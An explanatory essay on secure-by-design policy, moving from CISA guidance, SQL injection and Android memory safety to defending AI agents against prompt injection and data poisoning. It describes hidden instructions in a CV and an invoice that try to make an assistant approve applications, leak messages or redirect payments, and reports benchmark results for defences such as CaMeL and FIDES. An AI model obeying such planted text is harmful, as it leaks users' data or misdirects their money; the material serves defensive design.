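# Secure by design for AI systems: making providers responsible for their customers' security

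## What does secure by design mean, and has it worked in ordinary software?

Secure by design is the position that a product's maker, not its buyer, should do most of the work of keeping it secure. The maker removes or contains security risks before customers receive the product. Engineers have held versions of this view for decades. It became the joint advice of several governments on 13 April 2023, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. Nine other agencies also signed the document, including the FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A longer edition followed in October with 18 organizations named on the cover, and by then CISA had extended the idea to artificial intelligence. The approach has a track record in ordinary software, and the case for applying it to AI depends a good deal on how strong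 that record is.

Customers usually bear the work of dealing with security flaws in the software they buy. When someone finds a flaw in a product, the company writes a patch, and every customer has to learn about it, test it and install it before an attacker exploits the flaw. Customers pay for that labour, and they are falling behind. The 2026 edition of the yearly breach study by Verizon, the US telecoms company, covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. Exploiting software flaws overtook using stolen credentials as the most common way in, for the first time in the study's 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, a security vendor's summary, gives the share as 31% of breaches. The median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier, and the time to fix them completely rose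 from 32 days to 43, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. These figures don't prove that makers could have prevented the breaches more cheaply, but they make it hard to argue that customers only need to patch a bit faster.

Besides installing patches, customers often have to change a product's settings. Many products arrive with risky settings switched on, and the manufacturer supplies a hardening guide that tells customers how to make the product safer. The October edition of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* lists several problems with these guides. Some are hard to find, and some require the customer to write software. Others are written by engineers who do not know how attackers work, and these fail even when a customer follows every step. Millions of customers, often without a security team, also repeat work that a few manufacturers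 could do once.

### What the agencies asked for

The agencies define a secure by design product as one that "reasonably protects" against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure, which is a more modest standard than the name suggests. Secure by default is part of this, and means that the product is safe to use as delivered, with little configuration and no extra charge for security. The agencies compare it to the seat belt, which comes with every new car. They would also like makers to ship products with strict settings and replace the hardening guide with a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of relaxing each setting.

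The engineering starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system, how, and with what effect. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, so that an attacker who breaks in at one point gains little. The most important concept is the vulnerability class, a group of flaws that share a root cause, so a single design change can remove or reduce them.

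The agencies concede that secure by design products "will continue to suffer vulnerabilities", but they claim that a small number of root causes accounts for a large set of flaws. If they are right, a maker who removes one cause spares every customer an indefinite series of patches. This claim needs testing because, if most flaws are one-offs, secure by design is no more than ordinary diligence.

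The guidance consists of three principles, each with a long list of practices. The first is that manufacturers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. The second is "radical transparency and accountability", which includes keeping complete and accurate CVE records, the public numbered entries for known vulnerabilities. The third is that senior executives should lead the work themselves. In the April version, the first principle began with the statement that the burden "should not fall solely on the customer", and ownership came after it. The October version made ownership the headline. Both versions include the word "solely", so customers keep some of the burden, but the agencies did not specify how much.

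The new element in the first principle is its contrast between effort and outcome. Manufacturers tend to measure effort, such as money spent or tests run, whereas a customer security outcome is how secure customers are when they use the product. Suppose a maker builds multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) into its product, but sells it as a paid extra and leaves it off by default. The maker has done its job if judged by effort, but a customer who never buys the extra is as exposed to a stolen password as before. After a break-in, the maker typically explains that the customer had not enabled the feature. CISA and its partners want the maker to explain instead whether the feature would have stopped the attack and, if so, whether it will now consider turning the feature on for everyone at no charge.

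Security outcomes are hard to measure. The agencies propose field tests, in which the maker observes how customers deploy the product and whether its protections withstand attack. They warn against relying on a raw count of CVE records, the easiest number to get, because the count may rise at first when a company improves and looks harder for flaws.

People in the industry immediately pointed out that little of this was new. A week after the April release, three of CISA's experts agreed, noting that more mature industries call the same thing product quality or safety engineering. They gave many reasons why software makers had not already done it, including customers' demand for new features and the constant need to stay compatible with old versions, and thought economic incentives were a factor in all of them. In the joint guidance, the agencies acknowledge that taking responsibility for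 customers' security outcomes may raise development costs. They promise lower maintenance and patching costs in the long term, but give no figures.

### SQL injection, or how to remove a cause

The agencies' favourite example is SQL injection, and it repays a close look because the mechanism is simple enough to follow all the way down. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a web page has a box for a customer's name, and the program behind it pastes whatever the visitor types into a command:

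`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'Smith'`

The command and the name reach the database as a single string of characters, and nothing marks which part came from the programmer and which from the visitor. Now an attacker types `' OR '1'='1` into the box. The first quotation mark ends the name early, and the rest becomes part of the command:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '' OR '1'='1'`

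The condition 1 = 1 is true for every row, so the database returns every customer's balance. An attacker can use other inputs to alter or delete records.

Cleaning the input, for instance by stripping out quotation marks, is an unreliable fix. An attack through a number field needs no quotation marks, so the filter does not stop it, but the filter does stop a customer named O'Brien from logging in. A large program may also build commands in hundreds of places, each needing its own correct filter. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert issued after a large attack of this kind, calls such cleaning brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass. According to the October guidance, after a manufacturer fixes one input flaw, researchers or attackers usually find another path through the code that never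 received the fix.

A parameterised query works differently. The programmer writes the command in advance with a placeholder where the data will go. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) gives the example in this form:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The database parses this template first, which fixes the structure of the command. The visitor's text arrives separately, and the database treats it only as a value to compare with the names on file. If the attacker sends the same hostile string as before, the database looks for a customer whose name is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. No input in that position can change the command, so the programmer does not have to foresee specific attacks.

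Some parts of an SQL command do not accept placeholders, as GitHub notes, so programmers have to validate the input strictly there, for example by matching it against a fixed list of permitted values. Placeholders also protect only the queries that use them, so one forgotten query written the old way makes the software vulnerable again. This is why CISA and the FBI tell manufacturers to build the safe form into the libraries their programmers use and to check for it whenever someone submits a code change. Removing a class of vulnerability means making unsafe code difficult to write, which is a decision for the company more than for the individual programmer.

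The alert followed a 2023 attack in which the Clop ransomware gang stole data from corporate users of MOVEit, a file transfer product from Progress, through an SQL injection flaw, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and FBI Urge Renewed Effort to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* recounts. MySQL, a widely used database, had offered a way to prevent such flaws since 2004. Progress issued patches for three critical vulnerabilities between 31 May and 15 June. The security firm Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

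The industry has still not fixed the problem. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), an annual ranking by the organisation that maintains the standard catalogue of weakness types, places SQL injection second, up from third. The ranking draws on 39,080 CVE records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). Ranks are relative, so a rise of one place means little. Attackers may also exploit SQL injection less than its rank suggests, since a companion analysis by MITRE (2025) found it outside the ten weaknesses most common among vulnerabilities with known exploitation. Still, second place after 21 years is a poor result for a problem with a known solution. Parameterised queries work as intended, but software makers have not used them everywhere, which presumably explains why CISA and the FBI addressed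 their alert to senior executives.

### The Android evidence

SQL injection shows that a design change can remove the cause of a class of vulnerabilities, but not how deliberately removing a class affects a whole product. The best evidence of that comes from Google's work on memory safety in its Android operating system.

In the languages C and C++, the programmer manages the computer's memory by hand. A mistake can let a program write past the end of the space set aside for data, or keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. Attackers can often use such a mistake to run their own code. Memory-safe languages, such as Java, Kotlin and Rust, prevent most of these mistakes through checks, some of which happen before the program runs. Google (2022) reported that memory mistakes made up 36% of the vulnerabilities in Android's security bulletin in 2022 but 86% of the critical ones, and that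 over the preceding few years they accounted for 78% of the flaws that attackers were confirmed to have exploited on Android devices.

Around 2019 the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages, leaving most of the old code unchanged apart from bug fixes. The figures since then come from that 2022 report, Google (2024) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

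| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all Android flaws | Implied number of other flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | about 115 |
| 2025 | not given | below 20% | not given |

The targeted class of flaws shrank by more than four fifths in five years, although the count rose slightly in 2023, when people reported unusually many flaws. If the posts count in the same way, the last column shows that other kinds of flaw roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, and Google acknowledged at the time that the overall total had stayed at around 20 a month. Google answered that the remaining flaws were milder, because many were logic errors that give an attacker access to one particular resource, while a memory flaw can give access to everything a program can reach. That is a reasonable answer,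 and by 2024 the implied total had fallen as well, to about 150 for the year. Still, the falling percentage can mislead on its own, because a share also falls when other flaws multiply.

The numbers dropped quickly even though most of the old unsafe code was still there. Google's explanation is that most flaws are in new or recently changed code, because people keep finding and fixing the ones in older code. If the average flaw lasts λ years, the density of flaws in a piece of code after t years is proportional to e^(−t/λ). Google set λ at 2.5 years in a simulation of a codebase like Android's. At that rate, five-year-old code has e^(−2) of its original density, or about one flaw for every 7.4 in the same amount of new code. With the longer lifetimes from an independent study of open-source software, it has one for every 3.4. A software maker that stops adding unsafe code can therefore make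 its product safer without rewriting the old code, which improves with age and maintenance. This is probably the most useful of these findings for any company with a large legacy product.

The 2025 figures compare the languages directly. Android by then contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which the team had found one potential memory-safety flaw, a buffer overflow in an image library that it caught before any public release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, against a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. Chance cannot explain a gap of that size, even with a sample of one flaw. A count of one is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true expectation of five or six, and the density would then still be around 900 times lower than in C and C++. The Rust code is also young, much of it less than three years old, so people have had little time to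 find its flaws. Based on Google's own decay figures, half or two thirds of them might still be undiscovered, but explaining the gap would require 99.9%.

The same post also offers evidence on the cost question that the joint guidance left open. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than comparable C++ changes, and that engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. For this class of flaw, at this company, the safer method also seems to have taken less work. Engineers who volunteer to use a new language may be more skilled or motivated than average, which would make Rust look better than it is. The post reports considerable overlap between the two groups of engineers, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

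The Android record is limited as proof because it is a before-and-after comparison inside one company, with no control group, and the company assessed its own results. Over the same years, Google also hardened its old C and C++ code with new memory allocators, bug detectors and more automated testing. Google cautioned that correlation does not mean causation and that other factors may have contributed. Its best argument that the change of language mattered is that other projects adopted the same hardening tools without a comparable shift in the kinds of flaw they had. The timing also fits, the decline has the shape the proposed mechanism predicts, and the gap in flaw density is enormous. Together, this evidence makes a strong case that the change of language caused most of the fall in memory-safety flaws, but a weaker case for any exact share. The near-miss of 2025 also shows why the older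 defences stay in place, because the hardened allocator on most Android devices would have made that overflow impossible to exploit anyway.

Google's evidence does not fully meet the agencies' own standard, because Google counted flaws rather than compromised phones. Fewer memory-safety flaws probably meant fewer victims, since attackers had relied on them so heavily, but that is an inference. Google also owns the codebase, sets its rules and has the resources for a transition lasting many years. The joint guidance acknowledges that smaller manufacturers may struggle with many of its suggestions.

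### From software to AI

The October 2023 edition covers artificial intelligence in one paragraph. In it, CISA and its partners wrote that their advice also applies to manufacturers of AI systems and models. They said some practices might need modification, "but the three overarching secure by design principles apply to all AI systems".

Lai and Spring had given the reasoning behind that sentence in August 2023, in an article on CISA's website titled *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They argue that AI must be secure by design because it is software, and all software must be. They complain that talk of AI's mysteries distracts from ordinary failures in how companies build it. In their view, a program that loads a model file should be written in a memory-safe language and should not run code hidden in the file. AI flaws should have CVE records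 like any other flaws, and a product's list of components should include its models and their data.

Lai and Spring acknowledge that some problems are specific to AI. For example, an attacker can alter an image so that a model misclassifies it, which may hide an object from a security camera or cause a car to misbehave. They accept that such inputs differ in practice from the malformed inputs of ordinary software, even if the concept is similar. But they argue that AI-specific weaknesses matter mainly once the ordinary ones are under control, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can also use well-established methods to break into the server that runs it.

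The fact that AI is software is a sound argument for doing the basics. An AI product contains a great deal of conventional code, and everything above about parameterised queries and memory safety applies to that code unchanged. But it does not show that every class of AI flaw has a fix. In each of this section's success stories, engineers understood the root cause of a class of flaw and could design it away.

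The provider of an AI model or system is the organisation that develops it and supplies it under its own name, a role roughly like the manufacturer's in the 2023 guidance. The operator is the organisation that deploys the system in its own work or service. Operators increasingly deploy agents, which are AI systems that plan steps and act through tools such as email, files, browsers or code. The attack that most resembles SQL injection is prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is called "indirect" when the text arrives in a document, email or web page that the model reads. As in SQL injection, instructions and data arrive as one string. The cure for SQL injection was to have the database set the structure of a command before any data arrives, which depends on a strict grammar that ordinary language lacks.

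## Can a provider design out an attack when the model itself can be fooled?

A language model receives the provider's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this makes the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. His example is a recruiter's system that uses a model to score a CV. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve the application, and the model cannot reliably distinguish from the tokens whether the instruction came from the candidate or the recruiter.

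Developers can put markers around the CV and tell the model that everything between them is data. This makes attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out. Unlike the placeholder in a parameterised query, a marker doesn't fix in advance what will be treated as data. It is only more text, and the tokens inside the markers feed into the model's prediction just as the tokens outside do. Training a model to put the user's request first has the same limitation. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained for this purpose, and 9% of attacks still succeeded.

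David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The argument rests on how current models work and is not a proof, so someone may yet build a model that keeps instructions and data apart. But the nearest precedent is discouraging, because doctored images still fool vision models after more than a decade of research, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. For now, a provider has to plan as if no equivalent of the parameterised query exists.

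### Poisoned data and side effects

Attackers can also tamper with a model through its training data. A provider that trains on text from the public web cannot be sure every page is safe, and someone who plants pages there may be able to give the model a hidden behavior, such as producing a particular wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears. This is harder to remove than malicious code in an ordinary program, which a reviewer can find in a file and delete, because training spreads a planted page's effect across billions of numerical parameters, none of which looks malicious on its own. The provider may discover the problem only when the trained model misbehaves, and deleting the page from the dataset at that point does not change the model.

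The repair is also less predictable than a software patch. A patch usually changes a few lines, and engineers can work out which functions depend on them. Retraining shifts many parameters at once, so it can change behaviour that nobody meant to touch. In the AgentDyn results, Meta SecAlign cut successful attacks only from 12% to 9% compared with the Llama model it started from, but it completed 55% of ordinary tasks, up from 10%. Some of that gap may reflect how each model coped with the benchmark's tools. An equally large drop in completed tasks would break customers' products, and a provider can't rule one out by inspecting the changed parameters, so it has to test the whole model again.

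### What a 99% filter is worth

A common response to prompt injection is a filter, a second program that scans incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99^n

If a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100), and 69 attempts are enough for even odds. If the filter stops 99.9%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. Making the filter ten times better means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts, which takes little effort when a program sends them.

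Real attempts aren't independent. The formula overstates the chances of an attacker who keeps sending the same text to a filter that always blocks it. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. Defences that hold up against a fixed set of test attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found when they tested ten of them in *AutoDojo*.

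The provider also has to think about all its customers at once. If an attacker sends one hostile email to 10,000 customers of the same product, and the provider's filter misses 1% of hostile emails, 100 customers will be compromised on average, whether or not the misses are independent. The misses would probably cluster, because every customer has the same filter. Most hostile emails would then compromise nobody, and a few would compromise nearly everyone.

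Filters can also block legitimate work, because some instructions on web pages are helpful, such as a request to log in before checking out. Li and colleagues included such instructions in their test tasks and tried three filters. With GPT-4o as the agent and no attack under way, one filter cut the share of completed tasks from 53% to zero and another cut it to 10%. The third didn't interfere with ordinary work, but 27% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 38% with no defence. Filters do make attacks harder, and the attempts they block may give early warning, but they aren't enough reason to believe that an agent is safe to connect to a bank account.

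### Assuming that the attack gets through

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually repair such a program. If they can't, they can still limit its privileges and enforce those limits with ordinary software, whose decisions don't depend on how persuasive the text is. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who emails a company has no right to send messages from the company's accounts, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't have that right either.

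Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter version of the principle, in which untrusted input that an agent has taken in must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The best-known attempt to build this is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It develops the "dual LLM" idea that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads the untrusted input.

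Suppose a user tells an email assistant to "find the latest invoice from Harlow Paper and email the total to Dana in accounts." The invoice contains hidden text instructing any AI assistant to send the user's recent messages to an outside address. An ordinary agent opens the invoice, adds its full contents to the conversation and uses the model to choose its next step. If the model follows the hidden instructions, the agent sends the messages outside the company.

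In a CaMeL-style system, a planning model sees the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program before anything opens the invoice:

```
invoice = email.find_latest(sender="Harlow Paper")
total   = reader("What is the total due?", invoice)
email.send(to="Dana", body=total)
```

An interpreter, conventional software and not a model, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the invoice and stores it in a variable that the planner can name but not read. For the second line, it calls another model, the reader, which can see the invoice but has no tools. If the hostile text fools the reader, the worst the reader can do is return a bad answer. It can't send anything or add a line to the program.

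The interpreter also keeps labels on every piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define such labels for FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. An integrity label records whether data is trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from untrusted data becomes untrusted as well. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the system combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result:

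{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

In the example, the invoice is untrusted, so the total is untrusted too, even though the reader produced it inside the user's own system.

Before each action with consequences, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the general rule that a tool call goes ahead only if its label ℓ is within the policy's limit π for the call and each argument's label ℓᵢ is within that argument's limit πᵢ (ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ). A sensible policy for sending email would require the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but allow an untrusted body. Dana's name came from the user, so the email goes out. The user's messages stay where they are because no line of the program sends them.

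The confidentiality label complicates even this harmless case. Costa and colleagues treat the sender and recipients of an email as its permitted readers. Dana was not on the original message, so a strict policy would stop the assistant from telling her the total. The provider could relax the policy so that a trusted request naming Dana counts as permission, and most users would want that. But someone has to anticipate this case, and many others like it, for every tool. If the provider leaves customers to write these policies, it makes them responsible for securing the product, just as a hardening guide does.

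### What the invoice can still do

The hostile text can still corrupt the answer. If the reader can return any text, Dana could receive a message that tries to deceive her or one that attacks her own assistant. Requiring the reader to return only a number prevents both. The number may be wrong, but the company needs a check for false invoices anyway, since a supplier can also send one to a human clerk.

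Suppose the user instead asks the assistant to pay the invoice. The planner writes a sound program that reads the account number and amount from the invoice and uses them to make a bank payment. An attacker can redirect the payment without adding a step, by putting their own account number in the invoice. The fixed plan doesn't prevent this. The interpreter blocks the payment because the account number is labelled untrusted and the payment policy requires a trusted payee. A better-designed assistant would take the account number from the company's own supplier records and use the invoice only for the amount due, up to a set limit.

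Now suppose the user writes, "Deal with whatever Harlow Paper wants." The planner cannot write the program, because the steps depend on a document it isn't allowed to see. FIDES partly solves this by letting its reader return a yes or no, or a choice from a short list such as "schedule a meeting" or "forward this email", which the planner may see. A yes or no carries one bit and a choice among eight options carries three, too little to hold an attacker's sentence. Text in the invoice can still lead the assistant to choose the wrong item, but only from options the provider decided to offer. This method can't handle requests that no short list covers.

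These protections depend on trusting the user, the planning model and the tools' code, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning*. If a user copies hostile text from a web page into a request, the text goes directly to the planner. A provider can also defeat the protections with one wrong setting, such as labeling a shared calendar as trusted when outsiders can add events to it. The formal guarantee for FIDES covers only direct flows of data, so an outsider who can see which tools the agent uses may still infer something from the sequence.

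### The price in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the standard test for these designs, simulates an office suite, a travel site, a bank and Slack, with 97 ordinary tasks and a set of injected instructions. Li and colleagues write that CaMeL reportedly blocked nearly all attacks in this test and remained highly useful. Other teams later confirmed its security but not its usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack.

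*MetaPermit* (2026) investigated why, using a different underlying model. In 5,581 of its attack cases, CaMeL stopped the attack but left the user's task unfinished, and in 4,706 of those the agent made at most two tool calls before stopping. Often the model had failed to produce a plan in the form CaMeL's software expects. An agent that does nothing also carries out no attacks, so CaMeL's zero partly reflects inaction and is weaker evidence of security. The result depends heavily on how well the model works with CaMeL's interface, and *MetaPermit* presents its figures as out-of-the-box performance.

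Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and an undefended agent on the same tasks, both using GPT-4o. Injected instructions succeeded 152 times against the undefended agent and never against FIDES with its policy checks. Those counts exclude cases that the researchers, on inspection, judged harmless or wrongly scored. The figures were 160 and 3 under AgentDojo's own scoring. The attack was fixed, so the zero would not be convincing by itself. It deserves more weight than a zero from a filter would, because the policy checks depend on where data came from and ignore its wording. Without those checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through.

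The table gives the share of tasks completed when no attack was present. The last column is the share of tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds along the way.

| Environment | Undefended agent | Undefended agent plus policy checks | FIDES plus policy checks | Tasks whose steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
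| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 44% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% | 43% |

Averaged across environments with equal weight, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Costa and colleagues' headline claim is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policy checks. That is the right comparison for a provider that has already decided to enforce the policies. A customer choosing between a protected and an unprotected product would notice the 34-percentage-point gap between FIDES and the undefended agent.

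Some of the loss is probably temporary. Only 5% of tasks in the office suite depend on data, but FIDES's completion rate there was 16 points lower than the undefended agent's. Nearly 12 of those points were lost even with the policy checks off, so most of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble using variables whose contents it couldn't see. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES went from 41% to 68% on travel tasks. Better models won't help in the same way with banking, because many of those tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the design is meant to block.

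### Choosing what to give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for building agents, and CaMeL is an example of the one they call code-then-execute. Each pattern makes an agent more resistant to attack by limiting what it can do, and some limit it more than others.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent can no longer do | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Anything off the list, or any follow-up based on results | Nothing from inside documents, though a hostile user can pick a listed action |
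| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads anything | Choose a step in light of what it reads | Change the content of a step, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Reason freely across documents | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | A planner with tools never sees untrusted text, and a reader without tools does | Let the planner respond to what the text contains | Corrupt the values that the reader returns |
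| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program in advance | Handle situations that the program did not foresee | Corrupt the values that pass through the program |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Fit the answer to how the user put the question | Influence the step before the deletion |

A design pattern that barely limits one product can make another useless. A shop's customer service bot that links to orders or password settings needs only a fixed list of actions. For an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that the choice and order of steps should depend on untrusted messages, so they expect planning the steps in advance to reduce its usefulness only slightly. If the user wants all of this month's invoices forwarded, a map-reduce design can have one model check each file and output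 only whether it is an invoice, so the most a hostile file can do is get itself forwarded.

Coding agents are a much worse fit. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer, the coding model sees outside code only as a list of functions that follows strict formatting rules, such as a 30-character limit on method names. The model loses the explanations and worked examples, which are most of what a programmer reads documentation for. A less obvious loss is that an agent that answers questions from a database can't tell when it needs to try another query if it can't see the results of the first.

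Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think secure general-purpose agents cannot be built with current models, and they advise developers to build agents for particular applications. For a provider, this is as much a product decision as a security one. Much of the appeal of agents is that people can hand over a task without spelling out the steps, and their design patterns limit this freedom.

### Do these designs rule out general-purpose agents?

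There is good evidence for the objection that defenses such as CaMeL stop agents from completing useful tasks. Li and colleagues built the AgentDyn benchmark because they found AgentDojo too easy for these designs. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 AgentDyn tasks do, and they take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models tested, while undefended GPT-4o completed 53%. DRIFT, which plans first but lets a checking component approve departures from the plan, did better. With GPT-4o, it completed 30% of the tasks and let fewer than 1% of attacks succeed.

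AgentDyn consists entirely of tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, so CaMeL's score of zero there doesn't show that it is useless. How much this limits a real customer depends on how many of their requests are like that, and estimates differ even for AgentDojo. Li and colleagues count 6%, while Costa and colleagues, who use a broader definition, find between 5% and 44% depending on the environment. The AgentDyn testers also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents kept stopping to ask. This made the test practical, but it also removed the fallback that a cautious design would rely on when its plan runs out.

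Newer designs interfere less with the agent's work. *Kairos* (October 2026) describes a system that enforces security at the boundary where the agent's actions take effect. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1, the system cut successful attacks from 47% to under 3%. It completed 85% of tasks when no attack was present, about the same as the undefended agent's 83%. On AgentDyn it completed 52% of tasks, compared with 53% for the undefended agent. These are the developers' own figures, but they are the best evidence so far against the claim that protection must make an open-ended agent much less useful.

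The drawback of *Kairos* appears when someone attacks. With hostile text present, it completed 37% of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 56% for an undefended agent, so an outsider who can't steal anything can still stop a good deal of work. An attacker who adapted to the defence still succeeded in 8.8% of cases, down from 52%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. *Kairos* seems to have regained usefulness partly by accepting a risk that CaMeL's stricter design excludes.

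Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. An instruction to send an email has a clear meaning that a policy can check, but a click at a certain point on the screen might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the planner write out in advance what to do in every situation it could foresee. The average plan grew from 5 tool calls on AgentDojo to 41, with almost as many branches. They report keeping up to 57% of the performance of frontier models when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded, and 28% on a single attempt. The design fixes the set of possible steps, but the reader's description of the screen still determines which branch the agent follows, so an attacker can steer the agent within the plan. The researchers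 tried extra checks against this, but some attacks got past them.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) takes a less rigid approach, masking only the untrusted parts of the screen so that the planner can see the rest and adjust as it goes. According to the paper, treating the whole screen as untrusted "destroys utility", while trusting all of it gives up safety. The protection therefore depends on the system correctly labelling which parts of a page strangers can write to.

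The least favourable evidence comes from *INFUSE* (2026), which added a CaMeL-style control and a tool-permission system called Progent to agents running on five models. In nine of ten comparisons, the range of uncertainty for attack success overlapped with that of the undefended agent. Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by at least about two thirds on three of the four models with usable data. The paper limits its conclusion to its own adaptations, which work at the level of the shell, the command line through which a program can do almost anything on a computer. Working at that level probably explains much of the result, because a policy can distinguish sending an email from reading one more easily when they are separate tools than when both are commands typed into the same shell. Providers have to divide an all-powerful tool into separate ones before they can expect this kind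 of protection to work.

Almost any agent that handles open-ended work will leave some decisions to a model or a person. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that the structure around those decisions is still useful because it narrows them. Judging whether one proposed payment matches the user's request is a narrower task than reading a stranger's whole email and deciding what to do, and researchers can train and test a model for the narrower task. This seems right, although an attacker can still try to influence the model's narrower judgment.

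These results all come from simulated offices, shops and desktops, mostly with models older than the ones now on sale, but they are enough for a provider to act on. A provider can give an assistant with a known set of tasks a fixed plan and check every payment or message. The drawbacks are modest and should shrink as models improve. If an agent has to improvise, the provider can restrict its powers while it reads text from strangers, but should expect some attacks to succeed and limit the damage they can do. If that still leaves more risk than the customer can bear, David C advises that the job may not be a good use for a language model.

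## Which settings should an AI product ship with?

Restrictions on what an agent can do protect customers only if they are switched on. CISA and its partners report that many organisations don't know hardening guides exist, so they leave products on their default settings. The agencies also see many business systems whose administrators haven't set up multi-factor authentication, even though attackers want administrator accounts most. They give no figures, but the reasoning is hard to dispute. To change a setting, a customer has to know about it, understand what an attacker could do with it and find time to test the change, and a customer who does nothing keeps the default. Attackers can also read hardening guides to learn which settings to look for in customers who haven't changed them.

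The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) published jointly with agencies from 17 other countries, apply this to AI. Ideally, the secure setting is the only option. If customers need a choice, the default should be "broadly secure against common threats". Riskier capabilities should stay off until the provider has explained them and the customer has opted in. Providers should also weigh the business benefit of each new setting against its risk, since customers can configure it incorrectly.

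The rule is easy to follow when few customers need the risky option. But customers of AI products often pay for the risky capability itself, such as an agent's ability to edit files or a server's ability to run whatever code it receives. Four choices come up in most of these products.

| Choice | Insecure default | Secure default | Cost of the secure default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | A format that can run code when loaded, such as pickle | A format that holds only data, such as safetensors | Converting old files and shipping custom code separately |
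| AI servers | Anyone who can reach the server can use it | The server rejects requests without a credential | Getting the credential to every machine and client |
| Customer data and logs | The provider keeps everything and trains on it | Limited retention, training by opt-in, free audit logs | Less evidence for investigations and less training data |
| Agent access | The agent has all of the user's files, network and accounts | A sandbox with no network and only the files the task needs | Setting up access for each new kind of work |

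### Model files

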